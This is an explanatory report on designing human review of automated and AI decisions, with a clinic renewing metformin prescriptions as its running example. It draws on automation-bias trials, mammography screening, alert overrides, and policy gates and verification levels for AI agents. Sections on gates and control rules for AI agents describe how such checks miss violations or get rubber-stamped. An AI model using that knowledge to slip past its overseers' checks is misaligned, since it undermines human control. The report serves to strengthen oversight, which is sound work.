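Whether combining people with AI helped depended mostly on which was stronger alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people must have changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

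Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find experiments on generative AI and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong, but two largely separate sets of studies now show the same pattern.

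Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. This analysis was exploratory and can't show that the division of labour caused the improvement. Still, the finding fits the metformin clinic, where the program compares numbers and the pharmacist asks how the patient is. The people judging hotel reviews had no similar way to get more information.

Trials with doctors show how much the set-up of human review matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

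In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave clinicians the same cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%.

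These reviews were slow. Physicians in the 2024 trial spent 519 seconds per case with the language model and 565 without it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the averages were 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the clinician did. A metformin renewal is much simpler than a diagnosis, but a pharmacist who has fifteen seconds to review one can't be expected to get similar results.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

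Safety review is meant to catch the machine's errors, so average scores are a poor measure of how well it works. Researchers study how people handle such errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

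| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists agreed with it more than half the time. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because no hospital would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and choosing the wrong category on a graded scale doesn't always mean missing a cancer. But a reviewer who defers this much offers little protection on the rare occasions when the machine is wrong.

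Doctors respond to language models in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received sound advice from ChatGPT and others received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and were free to ignore the chatbot. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

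Some clinicians did worse after seeing the AI's analysis, even though Everett and colleagues planted no errors. Among those who answered before seeing it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In a trial covering 100 admissions, NYU Langone Health used an AI tool to draft hospital summaries. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of summaries by physicians, yet senior doctors found more errors in the AI's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

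Some evidence suggests the opposite. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessments with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale. But the result doesn't show how often they would have noticed a wrong assessment, and the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

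*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* points out that automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The pharmacist could make this error with the vomiting patient, because nothing on the screen suggests asking about the vomiting.

### Why prescribers override most alerts

Hospital software has warned doctors about dangerous prescriptions for many years, and doctors usually override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. For kidney-related alerts, which are the most similar to the metformin rule, the range was 74.4% to 97.1%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counts 850,672 medication alerts in 2023,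 and staff overrode 98% of them. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group.

Prescribers who override drug alerts are often right. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers read the records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors frequently override, so the share among all alerts is probably higher. Still, it is sensible for doctors to skim warnings once they learn that most are irrelevant.

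The habit of overriding warnings carries over to good ones. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 kidney alerts, of which prescribers overrode 78.2%. Reviewers examined 289 of these overrides and considered only 29.4% appropriate, mostly in cases where the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily. The 40 prescribers who had seen more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who had seen fewer. This difference is consistent with alert fatigue, although the 40 may also have had different patients.

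A hospital can make its alerts harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* compares three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2% and reminders only 1%. The hospital in the study used different levels for different kinds of problem, so part of the gap must reflect how serious the problems were. Not every rule should trigger a mandatory alert, because a mandatory alert raised in error stops treatment that the patient needs.

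Clinicians seem to override more specific alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) for all other patients.

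Presumably clinicians reason that a patient who has already taken a drug without trouble can take it again. Every metformin renewal is for a patient who has taken the drug before, so the clinic should expect the same reasoning there. A pharmacist who sees only "eGFR below 30" may think that the patient has been fine so far. The alert should instead read "eGFR was 47 in March and is 28 now", which shows why the patient's history with the drug is no longer a good guide.

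### A trial in which AI-supported review did better

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

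Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported procedure worked:

1. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the images at each score.
2. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
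3. The radiologist saw the score but read the image first without any marks on it. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then looked again with marks showing what the AI system found suspicious.
4. A radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists had instructions to recall the highest-scoring 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
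| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings needed for the first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |

AI support clearly reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44% without increasing false alarms, but its benefit for detection is less certain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. But only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the additional cancers detected may have been slow ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. Even on the most cautious interpretation, the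 women screened with AI support were no worse off.

Several differences may explain why these radiologists benefited from AI while those in Dratsch's experiment were badly misled. The Swedish trial used a real product, not a simulation with 30% of its answers wrong. The AI system mainly selected the images for which a second reader would be most useful, whereas in the usual arrangement a person sees a complete machine answer and accepts or rejects it. At least one person still read every image. About 70% of images had no AI marks, and readers looked at the rest before seeing the marks. The trial tested all these features together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. It also didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the AI system when it was wrong.

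A German screening programme separated the radiologist's judgment from the AI's even more clearly. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist using the AI system. If a radiologist called an image normal but the system rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

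Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, about one for every 117 women, and changed their minds 1,077 times. The second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every eleven alerts, though the other radiologist reading the same image might have caught some of them. Medication alerts, by contrast, are frequent and mostly irrelevant. The study wasn't randomised, but the clinic could easily copy the idea by letting the pharmacist decide first and showing an alert only when the program disagrees.

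### Whether requiring a reviewer can excuse a bad system

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He draws on evidence like that described above, which shows that people mostly can't do what such rules require. Requiring oversight anyway, he argues, makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would require agencies, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

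Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* similarly argues that medical device manufacturers use the clinician's review to shift risk from their products onto the people who use them. Hardian Health is a consultancy whose clients include the maker of a system that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, so it has a commercial interest in less review. The argument is still plausible, because the manufacturer of a device that needs a clinician's approval can always blame the clinician for errors.

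Gaube and colleagues are among those who think oversight can work. They concede, among other things, that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they see this as a failure of design. An organisation has to choose people for the job, train them, and give them enough time, information and control over the outcome. It also has to decide what it wants from them. Taking over when a system stops is the least demanding task, spotting the system's errors is harder, and working with it to perform better than either person or system could alone is hardest. Some of the work goes beyond individual decisions, since someone who examines a month of results may notice a faulty rule that no reviewer could see in a single case.

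The Swedish trial supports Gaube and colleagues because it shows a design that worked. It also supports Green's remedy because the researchers tested the procedure on 100,000 women before recommending it. Who has to prove what is still in dispute. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, and an organisation could easily appoint a reviewer and do nothing more. Green's argument against that practice is strong. If the metformin clinic doesn't know how many wrong renewals its pharmacists catch, it shouldn't count their review as a safeguard when deciding whether the AI system is safe enough to use.

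### Judging the case before seeing the answer

Both mammography programmes have the radiologist look before the AI system points to anything. The experiments with wrong advice seem to strongly support this order, but the direct comparisons favour showing the AI's output first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found one that compared the order of advice, which also favoured showing the AI's recommendation first.

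These results conflict less than they seem to, because when the AI is usually right, being swayed by it raises the average score. Everett and colleagues' AI was better than the clinicians, so the clinicians it influenced most did best. But a safety reviewer needs to notice the cases where the AI is wrong, and for that an independent judgment seems worth a somewhat lower average. Answering first also took longer, by about a minute and a half per case once Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

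A person's answer can also bias the AI. When clinicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI checker that sees the pharmacist's decision before making its own may simply agree with it. A solver doesn't have this weakness, but the language model that extracts facts for it could.

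The metformin clinic could hide the program's verdict from reviewers in cases that depend on more than a numerical threshold, such as a patient with a recent illness, and in a sample of ordinary renewals. It doesn't need an independent judgment on whether a value of 28 is below a threshold of 30.

### Showing the disputed fact and rule

A score such as "93% safe" gives the pharmacist nothing to check, but evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, but their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Jackson and colleagues' review included 13 medical studies of explanations and performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful because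 they led clinicians to accept it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes the effect of different explanation formats as unclear.

Most of these explanations tell the reader why the AI reached its answer. A formal check allows something simpler, because it can identify the exact fact and rule that decided the case:

- Rule: no renewal if eGFR is below 30.
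- Fact used: eGFR 82, typed in by hand on 3 March.
- Earlier results: 31 and 34.
- Not checked: symptoms, or whether the 82 matches the laboratory's report.

The pharmacist can check the figure of 82 against the laboratory's report in under a minute. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to confirm. The studies of explanations tested other formats, so the case for a display that allows this check is still an inference.

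Simple scores may also help reviewers judge automated advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

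The result is encouraging because the advice came from a fairly recent model and the remedy is easy to implement. But the trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, and an overall score can't show what happens when the light is green but the advice is wrong.

### Planted errors and workload

A clinic can test its own reviewers as Dratsch and colleagues tested theirs, by planting cases with known mistakes among the real ones. The planted renewals should include errors that the machine check passes, such as an eGFR of 28 recorded as 38, because only a person could catch those. The software has to stop planted renewals from reaching a pharmacy even if a reviewer approves them, and staff should know that the clinic uses planted cases.

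Measuring a pharmacist's detection rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a pharmacist catches 14 of 20, the best estimate of the rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. A small clinic could pool the results of all its pharmacists, which would also make individuals feel less singled out. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since someone who never meets a mistake has little reason to look for one. This benefit is a guess, because the trials described here used planted errors only to measure people's performance.

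The same measurements can help the clinic set a limit on workload. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits made doctors' diagnoses worse, and AI assistance brought them back to normal. This helps when the AI is right, but it also means that hurried reviewers depend on the system they are supposed to check.

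Checking every decision can be rushed and tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI system's known weaknesses.

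A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each of 200 renewals will need six hours and forty minutes, which leaves no time to phone anybody. The clinic would do better to decide the simplest renewals by machine check alone and send the pharmacist perhaps 40 cases, chosen for risk, with ten minutes for each. It could then gradually send more cases and stop adding them when the pharmacist starts to miss planted errors.

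### Training and the power to refuse

General training in AI seems to offer weak protection against wrong advice. The physicians whom ChatGPT misled had all taken a 20-hour AI course. The few studies of AI knowledge in Jackson and colleagues' review found that it either had no effect on performance or harmed it. Experience in the medical task helps more. Two studies in the review found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. In Dratsch's study, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though still less than half the time.

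Training pharmacists in how their own system fails would probably be more useful. They could practise finding twenty past mistakes, including copied digits, outdated results and symptoms that the rules don't mention. This is also an inference, but the clinic could test it by comparing detection rates before and after the training.

A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which tiredness can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. An organisation can take away the power to intervene without changing the job description. If refusing a prescription renewal means filling in a long form and explaining the delay to a manager, while approving it takes one click, most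 pharmacists will refuse only when they are certain.

Reviewers should be able to stop a doubtful prescription renewal at least as easily as they can approve it. Overriding the machine check when it blocks a renewal should be harder, because prescribers who could click past kidney alerts usually did so for poor reasons.

### What a "verified" label might do

A renewal that passes the machine check could reach the pharmacist labeled "formally verified". The label would be true, but the pharmacist might take it to mean that someone has checked the patient's kidneys, when the program has only compared a recorded number with a threshold.

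The German screening study is a fairly close parallel. Besides providing the safety net, the AI system tagged more than half of all mammograms "normal". Radiologists who used the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on images with neither a tag nor an alert. The shorter time alone doesn't show carelessness, because the tagged images were probably easier. A better test is to compare what radiologists found in tagged images with and without the AI viewer. The rates below follow from Eisemann and colleagues' published counts.

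| Images the AI system tagged "normal" | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists using the viewer found cancer in tagged images only a little more than half as often as those not using it, as we would expect if the tag made them less careful. But the comparison rests on 45 cancers, so chance could nearly explain the difference. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use, sometimes after seeing the tag in their list of cases, so the two groups of women may have differed. The recall rates suggest that the tag did not make radiologists less careful, since they should have recalled fewer women if they were clearing images without checking them closely.

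If the tag did cause the whole difference, reviewers missed about 16 cancers because of it, while the safety net helped them find 204, so the system still did good overall. The clinic could keep the benefit and avoid the harm by showing reviewers objections but not reassurance.

In one study covered by Jackson and colleagues' review, telling clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty. The label "verified" may be even more persuasive, because it suggests that nothing is left to check.

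The clinic could test whether the label makes reviewers miss more errors by showing it on a random half of the planted errors and hiding it on the rest. About 80 planted errors in each half would usually be enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%. Until then, it would be safer to replace the label with a statement of what the program compared, such as "recorded eGFR of 82 is above 30".

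### Loss of skill

People who mostly approve a machine's decisions get less practice at making their own. An experienced pharmacist may lose skill, and a new one may never learn what an implausible kidney result looks like. Hardian Health lists this loss of skill among its objections to routine clinician review. Hour-long experiments can't detect it, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their pooled estimates don't establish how working with AI affects skill over time.

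The worry deserves attention even without a measured effect, because the designs that work best depend on skilled people. The Swedish programme let only experienced radiologists read alone, and 12 of its 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If AI nearly halves the number of readings, new radiologists will have to gain the same experience from fewer images or take longer to gain it. Without that experience, they could be easier to mislead, as the least experienced radiologists were in Dratsch's study.

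The clinic could have each pharmacist decide a few renewals every week from the full record, with no proposal from the AI system and no machine check until afterwards. This would keep them in practice and let the clinic measure each year how well they decide alone. If their scores alone fall while their scores with the machine's help stay high, the pharmacists are becoming less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

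## Ordering the checks and settling disagreements

The metformin clinic now has a program that checks renewals against approved rules and a pharmacist who can question the result. The clinic still has to decide which check comes first, which renewals the pharmacist sees, and which decision stands when the two disagree.

### Four arrangements

The pharmacist could review every renewal after the machine check. Reviewing every case suits decisions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, such as starting chemotherapy, because a person can spend half an hour on each one. It fails when there are many cases and few mistakes. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, warns that people who must approve every irreversible step an AI agent takes end up approving everything, so the safeguard doesn't work in practice.

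The clinic could instead send the pharmacist only the renewals that the program blocks or can't decide. This works when the rules cover most of what can go wrong and the records are reliable. But nobody sees a false pass, so the renewals with the mistyped 82 and for the vomiting patient are both approved without review. This approach also works badly if most flags are false, as they were in the Berlin radiology simulation.

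In a third arrangement, the pharmacist and the program assess the same renewal separately, and software compares their answers. The German mammography programme used a similar arrangement when it alerted radiologists who had called a suspicious image normal. Separate assessments are most useful when each side has information that the other lacks. They require a full human judgment for every case, and they fail when both sides rely on the same wrong fact, such as the mistyped 82.

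Finally, people can set limits in advance, let the program act within them and audit a sample of its decisions later. This fits frequent decisions whose mistakes are small or easy to undo. The audit comes too late for anyone already harmed, and a badly chosen limit affects every case until somebody notices.

The clinic can use different arrangements for different prescriptions. Renewals with a recent eGFR taken directly from the laboratory could go out within preset limits, with a sample audited afterwards. Flagged renewals would go to the pharmacist, who would also judge a few others without seeing the program's answer. A first prescription for someone with poor kidney function would always get a full review.

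### A rule with three results

A mixed process needs a rule for sorting cases. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe software that stands between an AI agent and the systems it could change. For each proposed action, the software finds all the rules that match and returns the first of these results that applies:

1. Deny, if any matching rule prohibits the action.
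2. Review, if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
3. Allow, in all other cases.

A prohibition therefore prevails over any number of permissions, wherever they appear in the file. Evidence has to be of the right type, so ten weak documents can't replace the one a rule requires. If the metformin clinic has decided that every patient with liver disease needs a review, the rule would work as follows.

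| Proposed renewal | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR 82, no liver disease | Every condition for renewal holds | Allow |
| eGFR 82, liver disease | One rule requires review | Review |
| No eGFR on record | Required evidence is missing | Review |
| A new drug that the rules don't mention | No rule matches | Review |
| eGFR 28, liver disease | One rule prohibits renewal and another requires review | Deny |

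Some actions should go to a person even when the evidence is complete. VeriWeave Govern requires human review of every change to a live software system, even when the change comes with test results and a plan for undoing it. These documents show that someone has prepared the change properly, but not that an accountable person has accepted it.

In 60,000 synthetic cases, the software never allowed an action that the answer key marked for review or denial. The answer key follows the same logic as the software, so this mainly shows that the code works as intended. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran a more informative test by removing one control at a time. The software wrongly allowed 29% of all cases without the evidence requirement, 21% when prohibitions no longer took priority, and 13% when unknown actions no longer went to review. The percentages depend on how many awkward cases the researchers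 generated, but all three controls clearly matter.

The rule also gives people a lot of unnecessary reviewing to do. Two annotators independently labelled 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. Of the 80 actions they would have allowed, the software sent 30 to review. Two widely used rule engines, OPA and Cedar, also made 30 errors of this kind, so the cause is probably the cautious policy all three applied. With more specific rules, the software could allow many of these actions without weakening the prohibitions.

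A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on the same scenarios. It made four errors, all of which sent a case to review, and it allowed nothing that the annotators would have stopped. This result challenges the use of fixed rules, but the set had only 70 cases that a system should not allow. Zero failures in 70 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, which would be far too high for prescriptions.

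### A medication order when no reviewer is free

Sending a case to review helps only if somebody can review it. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a written policy that determines what an AI agent may do as the evidence changes. The policy contains mandatory conditions, or gates, each of which can pass, fail or remain unknown. The agent may act only under this condition:

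permit = (the next step is "act") ∧ (every mandatory gate passes)

One of Zabolotnii's examples is an agent that prepares a medication order. Under the contract, the order would proceed like this:

1. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the gate for current information fails. The agent refreshes the list and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
2. The list is now current. Another gate checks whether a clinician with the right credentials can respond before the deadline, given the length of the queue and the clinician's workload. If so, the order goes to that clinician.
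3. The clinician approves the order, rejects it or returns it for changes. An approval covers only the exact facts, rules and order that the clinician saw. If a new laboratory result arrives, the approval lapses.
4. All the gates run again. The order takes effect only if every one of them passes.

If no clinician is free at step 2, the order waits or stops, even after the deadline has passed. Sending a case to a clinician doesn't clear a failed gate. The clinician has to resolve the problem or take responsibility under a recorded policy and give a reason.

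A patient who waits two days for metformin will probably be fine, but a two-day wait for insulin could kill someone with type 1 diabetes. Zabolotnii accepts that stopping can harm patients by delaying care, and the contract has to name someone responsible for a safe fallback. For insulin, that could be an on-call doctor who must answer within an hour. The clinic should choose the fallback for each drug before it needs one.

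Many systems add up risk scores instead of using mandatory gates, so a good result on one check can offset a problem on another. A clinic, for example, shouldn't let a patient's excellent blood pressure compensate for a missing kidney test. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's example that quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for passwords adds only 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 to the sum, so it passes if the other risks are low. For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted sum gives the same decisions as mandatory gates only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one signal can stop the action by itself.

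Zabolotnii tested the gates on AI coding agents, not on medication orders. When another company's AI model wrote new test cases without seeing the gates, the gates let through 35 of 79 planted violations. Excluding violations that the gates weren't meant to detect or that resulted from the test set-up, they let through 16 of 62, or 26%. The best weighted sum missed exactly the same cases, because combining checks differently can't make up for a missing check.

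The final rerun at step 4 matters even more when a check can change the action. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the example of a purchasing agent that has the wrong price for an item. A data check corrects the price, which changes the quantity and the total, so an earlier spending approval no longer applies. The order of corrections can matter too. In a simulation where one check corrected the price and another cut the quantity to fit a budget, reversing their order changed the outcome in 86 of 243 combinations.

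At the metformin clinic, a program that lowers a dose after the pharmacist has approved it would have to send the order back for another review. It is simpler to make all automatic corrections first and have the pharmacist review the order last.

### What verification lets people skip

Metere's paper is about "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. By default, a person has to approve every irreversible action, such as a payment, that the agent takes while using a skill. Verification removes the need for that approval, but "only for what the verification covered". If a skill has passed tests for posting messages to one channel, it can post there without approval. A payment still needs a person's approval, and the skill has to be verified again if it is edited.

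Metere defines four levels of verification for an agent's skills: unverified, declared, tested and formally proved. At the "declared" level, a trusted person has examined the skill and vouches for its limits, and the agent may already take irreversible actions within those limits without asking. This seems too permissive for medicine, given how poorly law students spotted a planted error in code they were ready to certify.

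At the metformin clinic, a proof about the eGFR limit means the pharmacist doesn't need to compare the numbers again, but they still need to check the record and ask how the patient is. If the clinic adds a second drug, the pharmacist should review every renewal of that drug until someone has verified the new rules.

Once verification has made some human approvals unnecessary, the clinic can spend the time saved on cases where a mistake would do the most harm. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that checking every output equally makes little sense in medicine, because some errors matter far more than others. They would add checks where the clinical risk is high or the written rules are weak. Cheap AI models would sort the cases, better ones would look for problems, and the best would examine doubtful cases. People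 would see only cases that were still unresolved or especially serious.

This should spare reviewers many false flags, but the proposal includes no measurements, and each model in the chain could dismiss a genuine warning. The clinic would need to include dismissed warnings in its audit sample. It should also define "critical" by the possible harm, not by how unsure the model is, because the mistyped 82 looks like an ordinary case.

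### The Überlingen collision

Pilots on a collision course can't pause a doubtful decision, as a clinic usually can, so they have to know in advance which instructions to follow. Large aircraft carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have it, the two systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

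On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
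| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb", and the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

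Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The disaster came from mixing two methods that could each have worked alone.

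The controller didn't know what TCAS had told the crews, and was covering two workstations alone because a colleague had gone to rest. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual collision warning. The Tupolev crew's written rules didn't make clear whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their flight manual called air traffic control the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. International rules left the choice to the pilot's judgment.

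The BFU argued that pilots in this situation have no better information than TCAS. It recommended that they follow the TCAS command at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. It also recommended developing a way to send these commands to controllers automatically.

When a person rejects a program's instruction, others may still act on it. If a doctor overrides the metformin block after the program has told the pharmacy to supply a replacement, the patient could end up taking both drugs. The override has to reach everyone who received the original instruction.

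### Unsafe advice from ACAS X

A machine's mistakes become more dangerous when people have to obey it. ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's successor to TCAS, chooses its advice from a huge table of scores. The developers calculated the scores to make near-collisions (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) as unlikely as possible while limiting unnecessary alerts.

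While ACAS X was still in development, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with its developers to look for unsafe advice. For each possible instruction, they defined the positions and speeds from which following it is safe. They then used a theorem prover to establish a statement of this form:

safe start → [(advice; pilot's response; motion)*] no near-collision

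The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean the result holds for every possible course of events. The proof assumes perfect sensors, another aircraft that flies straight, and a pilot who starts to comply within a few seconds.

Finally, they compared these safe regions with the advice in the table. In a longer account, Jeannin and colleagues report checking 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, which took a computer cluster about eight days. In roughly 15 billion, the advice failed the safety condition if the pilot followed it indefinitely, although different advice would have met the condition. ACAS X can correct many of these cases with later advice. When the researchers allowed for one correction, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react.

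These counts exaggerate the danger, because the safety conditions are cautious and some of the combinations may almost never occur in flight. But some of the advice was clearly bad. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet higher, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will meet in 20 seconds. If neither changes course, the first climbs 660 feet and the second descends 500, so they pass about 560 feet apart. ACAS X issues the advice "do not climb" to the first aircraft. A pilot who obeys levels off almost exactly where the other aircraft is heading, which leads to a near-collision unless further advice arrives in time.

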